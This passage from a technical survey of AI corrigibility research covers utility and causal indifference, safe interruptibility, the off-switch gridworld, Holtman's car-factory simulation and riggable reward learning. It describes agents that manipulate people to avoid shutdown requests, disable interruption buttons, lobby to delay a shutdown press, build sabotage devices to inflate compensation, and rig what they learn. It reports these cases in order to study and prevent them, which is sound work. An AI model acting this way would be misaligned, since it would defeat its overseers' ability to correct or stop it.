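| Counterfactual expectation of U_N throughout | 5 | 5 |
| Bonus based on how the coin actually landed | 5 | 5 |

Either of the last two designs removes the incentive. In both, an arm that costs anything at all is worse than watching.

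The third row is the core of a design that Carey and Everitt call *causal indifference*. The agent chooses the policy that maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)].

The agent prepares for the button being pressed or not pressed, but treats neither as something it can make more likely. *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) shows how to simulate the counterfactual with a hidden three-sided die. One face very rarely comes up and triggers a mechanism that keeps the button from going down. Another, equally rare, triggers a mechanism that pushes it down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent's utility counts U_N only when the first mechanism acts and U_S only when the second does. Force applied to the button makes no difference in either of those cases, so the agent has no reason to press or protect it. The agent does have reason to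 gather resources and put off important decisions until it sees which utility function it will serve.

Taylor finds two problems with this. The agent ignores nearly all the probability, so it plans as if the state of the button had nothing to do with whether people want to press it. It will also accept bets that make sense only on that assumption. Suppose people are certain to press the button, and someone offers the agent a bet in which it gives up 1 unit of normal utility now and gets 2 units later only if the button does not register a press. The agent is sure to lose 1 unit, but it accepts because it would gain 1 under do(no press).

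Readers of the corrigibility paper worked out a bet like this in a 2014 forum discussion and noticed that whether the agent accepts depends on exactly what the counterfactual changes. If the offer depends on whether people *reach* for the button, the agent refuses, because people reach for it even in the counterfactual where the button registers nothing. Designers would have to keep other people from making offers that depend on the internal variable, and nobody in the discussion had a clean way to do that.

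The second problem is worse. If people push a shutdown button and nothing happens, they will try other ways to stop the agent, such as bombs. An agent that cares about normal utility only in worlds where the button fails has an incentive to prepare for those attempts, for instance by manipulating people into not making them. Taylor considers telling people not to use bombs if the button fails, but rejects the idea as brittle and unrealistic.

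The fourth row of the table avoids both problems because the payment depends on the agent's situation when the press arrives, including any bad luck it has already had. Versions of this idea also go back to the 2014 discussion. The agent uses the correct probabilities for the coin, the wire and the people, and its only false assumption is that it will go on pursuing U_N after a press. It turns down the bets above because the payment doesn't make up for money it has lost. In the comments on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, one reader argues that utility indifference with a known tweak against managing the news fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two utility functions, and wonders why Yudkowsky and Soares still present it as open. The reader seems to be right about the narrow problem, but the shutdown problem also requires the agent to keep the switch working,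 and a better estimate of forgone normal utility doesn't help with that.

### Machinery that doesn't stop

Indifference completely fails Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement, which concerns the agents the system builds. The shutdown utility the agent expects from a first action a₁ if somebody presses the button is v_S(a₁) = E[U_S | press ; a₁].

*Theorem 6.* Suppose one action has a higher v_N than another by ε, and a lower v_S by δ. The agent prefers the first action, however small ε and however large δ.

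This follows from Theorem 4, since v_S does not affect how the agent values its first action. In Soares and colleagues' example, an agent starts a construction project and writes new software to control the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines stop safely when somebody presses the button. Suppose this extra work reduces normal utility by 0.01 units, and that U_S is 0 if everything stops and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

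| Software | v_N | v_S | Balancing payment | Utility after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the button | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | **10** |

The part of the compensation that cancels the agent's gains from shutting down also cancels its losses. If an agent saves a hundredth of a unit of utility by making itself impossible to shut down properly, it receives 1,000 units to offset the resulting loss, so the small saving is enough to make it prefer that option. The same holds when the agent starts new processes or rewrites its own code.

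Soares and colleagues expected this failure to be harder to repair than managing the news, because such compensation is central to the technique. They add that Armstrong's version avoids the failure, but they don't explain how. It is hard to see how the version with the wire would avoid it. An agent that plans as if the signal never gets through has no reason to spend resources on machines that respond to the signal. Basing the bonus on how the coin landed doesn't help either, because the agent still plans as if it will keep working after a press.

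Causal indifference does better here, since U_S enters the agent's first choice directly. In the example, obedient machines are worth 9.99 + 0 and disobedient ones 10 − 1,000, so the agent writes the extra code. But the choice now depends on the relative scale of normal and shutdown utility, a dependence that the balancing payment had removed. If making its subagents obedient would endanger a project worth 5,000 units, a loss of 1,000 in shutdown utility will not stop the agent. A participant in the 2014 discussion worried about a similar case, in which an AI decides that it must take over the world to save it and that obedient subagents are not worth the risk of failure. The designers can raise the penalty, but then shutdown utility may outweigh normal utility in small decisions. Soares and colleagues object to telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs, because it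 might spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

They see a conflict between two of their requirements. A pure maximiser of normal utility would save the hundredth of a unit, so an agent that behaves exactly like one before a press cannot also give it up to stay correctable. They suggest that no simple combination of U_N and U_S may work, and that a solution may have to abandon utility maximisation. Yudkowsky and Soares later took the difficulties in such toy models as a sign that real systems would have difficulties too. Several commenters on the 2025 post object that the paper considered only expected-utility maximisers, and that the case for assuming advanced AI will be of that kind is weak. The objection does not refute the theorems, but it weakens the inference from six theorems about one kind of agent to the claim that correctable AI is hard to build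 in general.

### A detour around the button

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an agent with no interest in preserving its button can be dangerous even if it always obeys. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is from the person's behaviour. Carey's system has a one-in-ten chance of a sign error in its reward function that makes it misjudge a risky action. The action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, depending on what they want. When it is worth −50, a faulty system values it at 54 and takes it whatever the person says.

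The bug and the bad case occur together in 5% of games. Averaged over all games, this loses the person 2.5 units, and since no game can earn more than 2, the person expects to lose overall. A working shutdown command solves this. Suppose the system must pass through a "button state", in which it always obeys an order to shut down, before it can do any damage. The person can then ask for a safe action worth 1 unit and shut the system down if it tries to take the risky one. This earns 1 unit when the system works and 0 when it is faulty, an average of 0.9.

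Next, Carey adds a path that avoids the button state, and compensates the system for shutting down with the reward it would have expected from that state onwards. If the detour slightly reduces the system's reward, the system enters the button state and obeys the order to shut down, and the person's expected reward is again 0.9. If the detour slightly increases the system's reward, the system takes it, and no strategy gives the person a positive expected reward. Carey considers the second case as realistic as the first, because a system might find another use for the physical or computational resources that make up the button.

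The payment makes shutting down as good as carrying on only once a system has reached the place where people can shut it down, and it gives the system no reason to go there. Carey notes that the same game can describe a system deciding whether to remove the parts of itself that carry out shutdown, which makes the game a small example of Theorem 6.

A natural response is to calculate the payment earlier, so that it equals what the system would earn by avoiding shutdown. The system is then indifferent between the two paths, and which one it takes is undefined. The designers could tell it to break ties by following the person's instructions, but this design creates a tie in every state where shutdown is possible. The person would therefore make all those decisions, and there would be little point in giving the system autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

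### Obedient, but nobody asks

Carey and Everitt prove only that, under their four conditions, an indifferent agent obeys shutdown requests that can arise given how it behaves. They call this obedience "on distribution". A fully obedient agent would also shut down if asked in situations where nobody would in fact ask. The difference matters if people later change their minds about when to ask.

Causal indifference achieves full obedience on weaker assumptions than utility indifference. The agent receives a penalty of k units if it fails to shut down on request, and at least one obedient policy must be available to it. Utility indifference requires that *every* first action the agent might favour leave it able to shut down. Causal indifference also does not require both a request and its absence to be possible, because the agent imagines each of them directly. The remaining condition is much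 more demanding. For every sufficiently large k, the agent's best policy must keep the person vigilant, so that they request shutdown whenever continuing would be worse for them, and must keep shutdown harmless on average. Shutdown must be harmless because an agent could otherwise escape it by making itself indispensable.

Neither design makes the agent meet the vigilance condition, and a counterexample in the same paper shows how an agent that doesn't meet it can harm a person. In the example, a person is equally likely to want the agent to shut down or to continue. If the agent leaves them alone, they ask for whichever they want. If it manipulates them, they may fail to ask for shutdown when they want it, and they then lose 4 units of utility. Manipulating them gives the agent a slightly higher score on its normal objective, so an agent with either utility indifference or causal indifference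 manipulates the person and then does exactly as they say. The person's expected utility is −¼, whereas shutting the agent down at the start would have given them 0.

The agent in this example manipulates because doing so benefits it in some other way, and the missing request is an unintended side effect. Carey and Everitt's main example elsewhere in the paper, a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it, could plausibly harm people in the same way. Whatever keeps users talking may also keep them from noticing that they would rather stop. Neither a compensating reward that removes the incentive to prevent a press nor a counterfactual that treats the request as fixed prevents this.

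Carey and Everitt propose imposing the missing properties directly, with an algorithm that maximises reward over only those policies that guarantee obedience, guarantee vigilance and keep shutdown harmless on average. If any such policy exists, the result is safe by definition. They also prove that safety is no longer guaranteed if the agent lets vigilance lapse even occasionally, because some human preferences would make its policy worse than immediate shutdown. But whether a person counts as vigilant depends on their true utility function, so a literal implementation needs to know that function. Designers who knew it could tell the agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a button. Carey and Everitt therefore treat their definition as a target for approximate methods, such as AI advisers that debate the merits of a plan, and leave open how close those methods can get to guaranteeing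 vigilance.

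## Indifference in agents that act and learn over many steps

The three-step model gives the agent one action before the signal and one after it. Most agents act many times, so an early action can increase the reward available under a later goal. Some agents are also still learning when people interrupt them. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) adapt indifference to longer histories in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, using the example of a robot that works at a concert venue.

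### The robot that hands out too many wristbands

The robot starts at the entrance. It can give each guest a wristband that marks them as an adult, refuse to give them one, or ask for identification (ID). Half the guests are adults, and a guest's appearance matches their true age group two-thirds of the time. Staff then check the ID of a random 1% of guests and correct any wrong decision. Later the robot serves drinks at the bar, where the wristbands show whom it may serve.

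At the door, the robot loses 1 point if it asks for ID and 1 point if staff correct it. At the bar, it gains 1 point for serving a guest with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving a guest without one. If each I below equals 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the two reward functions are

R_door = −I_ask − I_corrected,

R_bar = I_drink · (2 · I_wristband − 1).

Each reward works on its own. A robot that maximises R_door gives wristbands to the guests who look like adults and never asks for ID, and one that maximises R_bar serves exactly the guests with wristbands. But a robot that maximises their sum gives everybody a wristband. This earns it 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 for going by looks, because staff catch only one guest in 200 and the robot can sell a drink to all the others.

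The whole difference comes from guests who look underage. Of 300 such guests, 200 are minors and 100 are adults, and on average staff check two of the minors and one of the adults. If the robot gives all 300 a wristband, it loses 2 points for the two minors and sells 298 drinks at 1 point each, for a total of 296. If it refuses them all, it loses 1 point for the adult and earns it back by selling that adult a drink, for a total of 0. R_bar treats the wristband as evidence of age even though the robot decides who wears one.

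Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that several changes to the reward remove the problem. For the same 300 guests, three of them work out as follows:

| Reward | Give all 300 a wristband | Refuse all 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of door and bar rewards | **296** | 0 |
| Corrective reward between door and bar | −2 | **−1** |
| Causal counterfactual | −1 | **0** |
| Effective disbelief | −1 | **0** |

### A corrective reward at the change of goal

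The corrective reward treats the evening as two goals in succession. The robot maximises R_door at the entrance and R_bar afterwards, and at the changeover it receives a balancing payment of

C = V\*(R_door) − V(R_bar).

Here V\*(R_door) is the highest total reward the robot could expect under R_door, given what has already happened, and V(R_bar) is the reward it expects at the bar. For a guest with a wristband, the compensatory reward subtracts the one point the robot will get from the drink. At the door, the robot therefore gains nothing from future sales and behaves as if R_door were its only goal, much like an agent built to ignore future changes of goal. At the bar, the compensatory reward is already fixed, as in the three-step model, so the robot maximises R_bar.

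This method needs a change of goals whose timing the agent doesn't choose, and an estimate of each goal's value at that moment. It doesn't need a random event. The estimate must be the agent's own, even if it is wrong, because the compensating reward has to cancel the gain the agent expects.

A weakness of the compensatory reward is that an agent loses nothing by deleting it. Before the changeover, the agent expects this reward to cancel whatever it will gain under the new goal, so it is indifferent to what happens to the reward and to how it will behave later. In 2010 Armstrong hoped that an agent with his adjustment would have no reason to remove it, but the agent also has no reason to keep it.

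Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest cancelling slightly less than the full amount, by subtracting (1 − ε) · V(R_bar) for some small ε. This gives the agent a small stake in the new goal, but it also brings back some of the old incentive. With the 300 guests in the table, the robot loses one extra point at the door and gains 297 extra sales by handing out wristbands, so it starts doing it again once ε exceeds 1/297, about a third of one per cent.

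### Events outside the robot's control

The causal counterfactual resembles Taylor's hidden die, with the random staff check in place of the die. The robot keeps its door reward. At the bar, it gains a point for serving a guest only if staff checked that guest and found an adult, and loses a point only if they checked and found a minor. The robot usually doesn't know whether staff have checked a guest. But a guest with a wristband may be an adult whom staff have checked, and cannot be a minor whom they have checked, because they would have removed the wristband. Serving that guest therefore has a positive expected reward. Similar reasoning gives a negative expected reward for serving a guest without a wristband, so the robot still serves only guests with wristbands.

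The robot gains nothing by handing out more wristbands, because that doesn't change how many adults the staff check. People also keep real control over the robot, since adding or removing a wristband changes whom it serves. Another method in the paper gives up that control by relying on what would have happened under a default policy, such as checking everybody's ID.

For this to work, the robot must have no influence over which guests the staff check, and a check must result in the correct wristband whatever the robot did earlier. Whether staff checked a guest must also be independent of whether the robot serves that guest. The robot must never be certain that no check took place, because if it were, nothing it did at the bar would affect its reward.

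*Effective disbelief* makes an agent act as if some event Z could never happen. The designers replace the reward R with

R′ = c · I_Z + (1 − I_Z) · R,

so that the agent gets a constant c whenever Z occurs. Its expected reward is then P(Z) · c + P(not Z) · E[R | not Z]. If the agent can't change the probability of Z, its choices affect only the last term, which is exactly what an agent that thought Z impossible would maximise. For the robot, Z is "staff do not check this guest". It behaves as if staff checked everybody, so it goes by looks at the door.

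The designers have to be able to recognise Z, but they don't have to know how likely it is. The agent must be unable to affect Z. If c were 5, for example, a robot that could distract the staff would do so, because it would earn 5 points for an unchecked guest and at most 1 for a checked guest.

Both methods make the robot's behaviour towards all guests depend on the 1% whom staff check. This is harmless when staff choose guests at random, because the sample resembles everyone else. If staff checked only on quiet evenings, and the robot knew this, it would have no reason to behave well at the bar on busy ones.

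### Why Q-learning ignores interruptions

Sometimes people want to override an agent's actions for a while without changing its goal. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) points out that the same kind of compensatory reward covers this case. The reward should equal the difference between the value the agent expects under its own policy and the value it expects under the imposed one. Some learning algorithms estimate values independently of the policy the agent is following. For these algorithms the difference is zero, so they need no compensatory reward.

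Orseau and Armstrong had already proved results of this kind in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They describe a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting boxes inside. It often rains, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. If the robot counts these interventions as part of its task, it learns to stay indoors. An agent is *safely interruptible* if it learns the policy that would be best without any further interruptions, however often people have interrupted it.

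In their framework, an interruption forces the agent to follow another policy for a time, such as standing still. The difference between two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, then comes down to one term. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the discounted future reward expected from taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate towards a target:

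Q-learning: r + γ · (highest Q-value of any action in s′),

Sarsa: r + γ · (Q-value of the action actually taken in s′),

where the discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If an operator forces a bad action in s′, Sarsa's target falls. The target for Q-learning stays the same, because it assumes that the agent will take the best action next.

Orseau and Armstrong give an example with a discount factor of γ = 0.5. An agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, which is worth 1.8, or move to a second state and earn 1 per step, which is worth 2. In the second state, an operator may force it to take an action that earns nothing. If this happens at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75. Sarsa therefore learns to stay where nobody interrupts it, while Q-learning still learns to move. Sarsa can be fixed by computing its update target with an action drawn from the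 agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning rates that shrink suitably. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while its own policy gradually stops choosing at random. An operator who could always interrupt in some state might prevent the agent from ever trying certain actions there. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let each interruption take effect only with a probability θ that rises towards 1. For example, the rate of random exploration at step t can be c/log t and θ can be 1 − c′/log t, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. After a million steps, an interruption still fails about 7% of the time with c′ = 1 and about 0.7% with c′ = 0.1.

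That is awkward for an emergency stop. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) note that such slow schedules are meant for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that θ could rise faster in practice.

Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker form of the result for an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment. They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. It shows that a highly capable agent can be indifferent to interruption, but the proof covers only an agent whose learning rule leaves interruptions out.

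Researchers often summarise these results with a rule that *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) shows to be unreliable: *off-policy* algorithms, which can learn about one policy while following another, ignore interruptions, and *on-policy* algorithms, which learn about the policy they follow, do not. One on-policy generalisation of Sarsa behaves like off-policy Q-learning, and other on-policy methods behave differently again. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the version of Sarsa that learns from the agent's chosen action ignores the override, while the version that learns from the modified action tries to disable the off-switch. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) calls research on action modification the closest formal match for temporary overrides of a drone's navigation.

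Safe interruptibility can also fail when several agents learn together. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is close behind, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam stops braking. This can happen even if each car uses an algorithm that would be safely interruptible on its own. If the cars can detect interruptions, they can avoid the problem by discarding the affected experience before learning from it.

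If people switch a robot off at two o'clock every night, they want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. An agent that ignores interruptions when planning won't do that, and Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution.

### The off-switch gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of these predictions at DeepMind. An agent on a small grid loses 1 point per step and gains 50 points for reaching a goal. The direct route goes through a corridor with an interruption tile, which half the time holds the agent in place until the run ends after 100 steps. The agent can take a longer route to step on a button that disables the interruption. The researchers also kept a safety score, hidden from the agent, that counted only the reward from uninterrupted runs. Unlike the agent's reward,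 this score favoured leaving the button alone.

A2C and Rainbow were each trained for a million steps. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to disable the interruption. Rainbow, an off-policy relative of Q-learning, took the direct route and accepted the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

Rainbow did this only after a small change to its code. When the agent tried to move left from the tile, the interruption replaced that action with a move up into a wall, so the agent stayed in place. The changed code recorded "up" as the action taken. If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have learned that moving left often leaves the agent stuck, and the interruption would have affected its value estimates.

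The result supports the mathematics, but it comes from two algorithms on one small grid, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. In another grid from the same study, an agent can do worse by ignoring changes to its own behaviour. Drinking a flask of whisky earns 5 points but makes the agent move at random most of the time, so it struggles to reach a prize of 50. Rainbow drank the whisky because it estimated future rewards as if it would act well afterwards. The same system learned to avoid the whisky when it used Sarsa's update rule instead.

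In the off-switch grid, the agent can reach the disabling button, and the researchers tested whether it had a reason to use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends also putting such controls out of the agent's reach, by building shutdown and override mechanisms that run outside its reasoning loop with system-level privileges.

### Holtman's car factory

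Agents that plan ahead need a compensating reward even if their learning rule ignores interruptions, because they can foresee a change of goal. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated such an agent running a car factory. In each of 25 time steps, it can build ten petrol cars or ten electric cars. A petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and −2 points after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. If the agent does nothing to influence them, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent can also lobby for an earlier or later press, but it then builds nine petrol cars in that step instead of ten.

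The simulated agent predicts the future perfectly and chooses the best plan, discounting each later step by a further 10%. It doesn't learn. Without a correction, it used any lobbying power it had to delay the button press. When one round of lobbying could delay the press by two steps, the button was never pressed.

A fixed reward, like the fixed shutdown payoff, can remove this incentive only if it is set to exactly the right value. When Holtman raised the post-press reward for an electric car to 2 points, the agent stopped lobbying. At 1.5 points it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one.

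Holtman's balancing term works out the right amount at the moment of the press:

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S).

R_N and R_S are the rewards that apply before and after the press, and each V is the discounted future reward the agent would earn under that goal, starting from the world as it is now. With 19 steps left, petrol production would be worth about 173 points and electric production about 86.5, so the agent receives about 86.5. With this term, the agent built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards. It never lobbied, even when one round of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

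The main difference from the payment of Soares and colleagues is that Holtman's calculation starts from the present state, while theirs starts before the agent's last action. Holtman simulated their version too. Because the agent could predict the press with certainty, calculating the expectation given "no press" required dividing by zero. Leaving out the conditions avoided this, but the calculation still replayed the last action. If the agent had just built nine petrol cars while lobbying, each car counted for 2 points under one goal and −2 under the other, so the payment included an unearned bonus of 36 points. An agent with strong lobbying power therefore pushed for an early press to collect the bonus sooner.

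Holtman also tested the button-pressing arm. The agent could build the arm for free and then gamble on making either twenty cars or none. If it lost, the arm pressed the button. The agent with the conditional payment gambled even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent refused whenever the chance was below 50%, so it no longer gained from managing the news.

The term does not make the agent look after what it will need later. In one run, the agent spent step 6 improving a petrol line it would never use. In another, it could have saved its electric production line from future destruction by giving up a single car, but it didn't, and it later stood idle. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 points for any situation in which an agent pursuing R_S could not earn at least 5 points. The agent then protected the electric line, and it built a second petrol line it could stop instead of one it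 couldn't. But the penalty doesn't cover a subagent that makes only petrol engines, because R_S counts only finished cars.

An agent has a reason to keep Holtman's term, unlike the corrective reward in the wristband example, because without the term it would waste production on lobbying. When a character in the simulation offered petrol cars in return for removing the term, the agent refused four and accepted six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for any change to its reward function, the agent required about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that a penalty this high could also make an agent devote too many resources to guarding against tiny risks, or give in to threats that aren't very credible.

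The agent can also inflate the compensation term. To calculate V(R_S), it models a world in which its reward function is R_S alone. While trying to complete a proof, Holtman noticed that the agent could build a device that reads its reward function and sabotages electric production if it finds R_S alone. The device would never go off in the real world, where the agent has the combined reward function, but it would go off in the calculation. This lowers V(R_S) and raises the compensation, so the agent built the device and lobbied for an early press. An improved version of the term keeps the real reward function in the modeled world, so the device doesn't go off there either.

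### Separate reasons to touch the button

Holtman's term cancels the agent's interest in the change from one goal to the other, but not any other benefit that the normal utility attaches to pressing or disabling the button. He tests this by letting the agent do either at step 3. Either action multiplies production during that step by a factor P_f, so the factory makes 1% fewer cars than usual if P_f is 0.99 and 1% more if it is 1.01.

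| P_f | What the agent does at step 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Builds cars as usual |
| 1.00 | Is indifferent between building cars, pressing the button and disabling it |
| 1.01 | Presses the button or disables it, and is indifferent between the two |

A normal step earns 20 points, so touching the button earns 20 · P_f. The balancing term makes everything after that step equally valuable whether the button is working, pressed or disabled, so the agent only compares 20 · P_f with 20. A gain of 0.2 points is enough to make it disable the button permanently.

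The same holds for any other benefit of tampering, such as the raw materials that Armstrong's AI gets by dismantling the button.

Holtman proposes keeping P_f below 1 by making tampering difficult. For example, the agent could keep its normal goal only while it received regular permission messages, signed with a secret key held at a remote centre. People would press the button by stopping the messages. To disable the button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre.

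Holtman thinks such measures are usually not very difficult, but they have the same limits as a penalty for manipulation. Designers can't be sure how much the agent might gain by tampering, and the agent may have an easier option than attacking the centre, such as persuading the people who work there. Holtman reports a case in which an agent provably meets all his requirements and still lobbies people for other reasons.

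## Riggable learning: choosing the reward by choosing what to ask

The robots in the concert venue and the car factory serve goals that their designers wrote in advance, but some agents learn their goals from people's answers, which depend partly on the questions the agent asks. Armstrong described in 2015 how an agent that follows its current values while learning its future ones has a motive to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues made this precise in 2020 by defining when an agent's behaviour can shift the goal it expects to end up with.

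### From histories to goals

In their model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and makes an observation after each one. The full sequence of actions and observations is a complete history, h. An *environment*, μ, gives the probability of each observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a *prior*, ξ, which assigns a probability to each environment. The prior and the agent's policy, π, together determine the probability of each complete history, P(h | π, ξ).

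A reward-learning process, ρ, then assigns each reward function R a probability, P(R | h, ρ), of being the right one, given that h happened. Any rule of this form counts, including "adopt whatever goal is written on the ground", even if the agent wrote it. *Learning and manipulating learning*, the forum post that introduced the paper, calls "learning" a generous name for such a rule, but keeps the word because people usually regard asking a programmer as learning, and an agent can manipulate that too.

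The agent maximises the reward it expects under the reward function it ends up with:

V(π) = Σₕ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

The inner sum scores a single history. If the process gives a 70% probability to a reward function that scores the history at 10 and a 30% probability to one that scores it at 0, the history's overall score is 7. The outer sum averages these scores over all the histories the policy might produce. Since h appears in both P(R | h, ρ) and R(h), an action can raise the total either by earning more under a given reward function or by making a reward function that scores the history higher more probable.

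### The child and the two parents

A child asking a parent for career advice is the smallest example of this model. The child takes one action, asking the mother or the father, and makes one observation, "banker" or "doctor". There are four possible environments, one for each pair of answers the parents might give. The learning process assigns probability 1 to whichever career the parent names. After every history, the banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1.

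When the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", asking the mother is worth 10 and asking the father is worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning.

The child may also be unsure what each parent will say. If the mother says "banker" with probability p and the father with probability q, asking her is worth 1 + 9p and asking him is worth 1 + 9q. The child therefore asks whichever parent is more likely to say "banker", regardless of which parent gives better advice.

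### Riggable and unriggable

To tell learning apart from choosing, Armstrong and colleagues compare the goals that different policies lead to. After a history h, the agent may still be uncertain between several reward functions, so they take the weighted average, which is itself a reward function:

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

An even mixture of R_B and R_D, for example, is a reward function that gives 5.5 after every history. A learning process is *unriggable* if, from every point the agent can reach, the expected value of e is the same under every policy. In symbols, for every partial history h′, the sum

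Σₕ P(h | h′, π, ξ) · e(h)

does not depend on π. If it does depend on π for some partial history, the process is *riggable*.

In the parent example, asking the mother leads on average to p·R_B + (1 − p)·R_D, and asking the father leads to the same mixture with q in place of p. The two are equal only if p = q. The same rule, "do what the parent says", can therefore be riggable or unriggable depending on what the child believes:

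| What the child believes | Expected goal after asking the mother | Expected goal after asking the father | Riggable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | R_B | R_D | Yes |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | No |
| Each parent separately is equally likely to give either answer | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | No |

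In the second row, the child learns a fact that is the same whichever parent they ask, so the process is uninfluenceable as well. In the third row, the choice of parent can still change the child's goal, but not on average.

The condition has to hold at every point, not just at the start, because an agent may find things out before it officially asks. In the third row, for example, the child might first overhear the mother on the phone and learn what she would say. Overhearing doesn't count as asking, so the child can still choose which parent to ask. The child asks the mother if she would say "banker" and asks the father otherwise. The child now becomes a banker 75% of the time instead of 50%, and the value rises from 5.5 to 7.75.

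*Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that is trying to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one who always tells the truth and one who always lies. It could ask one of them at random and adopt the answer as its goal, or it could first work out which guard is honest and then adopt that guard's answer. Only the second method is riggable. Suppose the AI is almost certain that the red guard is honest and will probably say "cake", but death is much easier to provide. Because the AI adopts a goal only once it is sure which guard is honest, it does better to leave the question unsettled, or to take control of the red guard and force the answer "death".

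The random question gives the AI no such opportunity, but an unriggable process can still be a very bad source of information. The AI learns what the guard says, and if that guard is the liar, it goes on to provide the opposite of what people want.

### Fair games and expected evidence

For an unriggable process, the expected reward function is well defined partway through a history, because it doesn't depend on what the agent will do next. Write it as e(h′). For any next action a, averaging over the possible observations o gives

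e(h′) = Σₒ P(o | h′a, ξ) · e(h′ao).

So the agent's expected goal after its next step is the same as its expected goal now. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler can change how much the money swings by betting more or less, but no choice of bets changes the average.

*Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a tossed coin that the agent hasn't seen, where heads means one reward function and tails another. If the agent doesn't look, its belief stays evenly split between the two. If it looks, it becomes certain of one or the other with equal probability, which changes the spread of its possible beliefs but leaves their average at an even split. But if the agent can turn the coin to heads, it becomes certain of the first reward function, and the average shifts.

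The post connects this to the conservation of expected evidence, a rule of ordinary probability. Someone who expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident of rain should already be more confident today. An agent with a riggable process can violate the rule because it can predict, and choose, which way its "evidence" about the goal will move.

In a comment on *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey guesses that a process is unriggable when the agent's decision has an average treatment effect of zero on the reward function. In a medical trial, a drug's average treatment effect is the average difference it makes to patients. This can be zero even if the drug helps some patients, provided it harms others equally. Similarly, asking the father instead of the mother can change the child's goal in particular families, as long as the changes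 cancel out across families.

### Losing on every goal at once

So far the child gains by rigging and loses nothing under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues then subtract 1 from both reward functions if the child asks the mother. The child still knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

| | Score under R_B | Score under R_D | Goal the child adopts | Score under that goal |
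|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | **9** |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

The child does better to ask the father, whether they should be a banker or a doctor. They ask the mother anyway, because asking her gives a reward of 9 and asking the father gives 1. They would ask her as long as the penalty for doing so was below 9.

Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. One policy sacrifices reward with certainty to another if, under every reward function the process might return, its best possible outcome scores lower than the other policy's worst. This is a much stronger condition than taking a bad risk, which could still turn out well.

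*Proposition 6.* If a learning process is unriggable, a policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.

For each reward function, the proof uses a threshold between the rewards of the two policies. Suppose asking the mother still lowers the reward by 1, but each parent is now equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", so the process is unriggable. Under R_B, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father yields 10, so the threshold can be 9.5. Under R_D, the rewards are 0 and 1, so it can be 0.5. Asking the father scores above the threshold under both reward functions, and asking the mother scores below it. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, so the average threshold is 5 for both. Asking the father must therefore be worth more than 5 on average, and asking the mother less. The actual values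 are 5.5 and 4.5, so the child asks the father.

In the riggable version, the thresholds no longer average out to the same number. Asking the mother still gives more than asking the father (9 versus 1), even though 9 is below her threshold of 9.5 and 1 is above his threshold of 0.5.

The general proof assumes that the thresholds chosen for individual reward functions extend consistently to mixtures of them. This holds if there are only two reward functions, or if none of them is a weighted combination of the others. Armstrong and colleagues do not state this restriction, and without it the proposition can fail. In the following example, an agent chooses action A or B and then sees the result of a fair coin flip. The action and the result together determine which of four reward functions it learns. Bold marks the score the agent actually receives.

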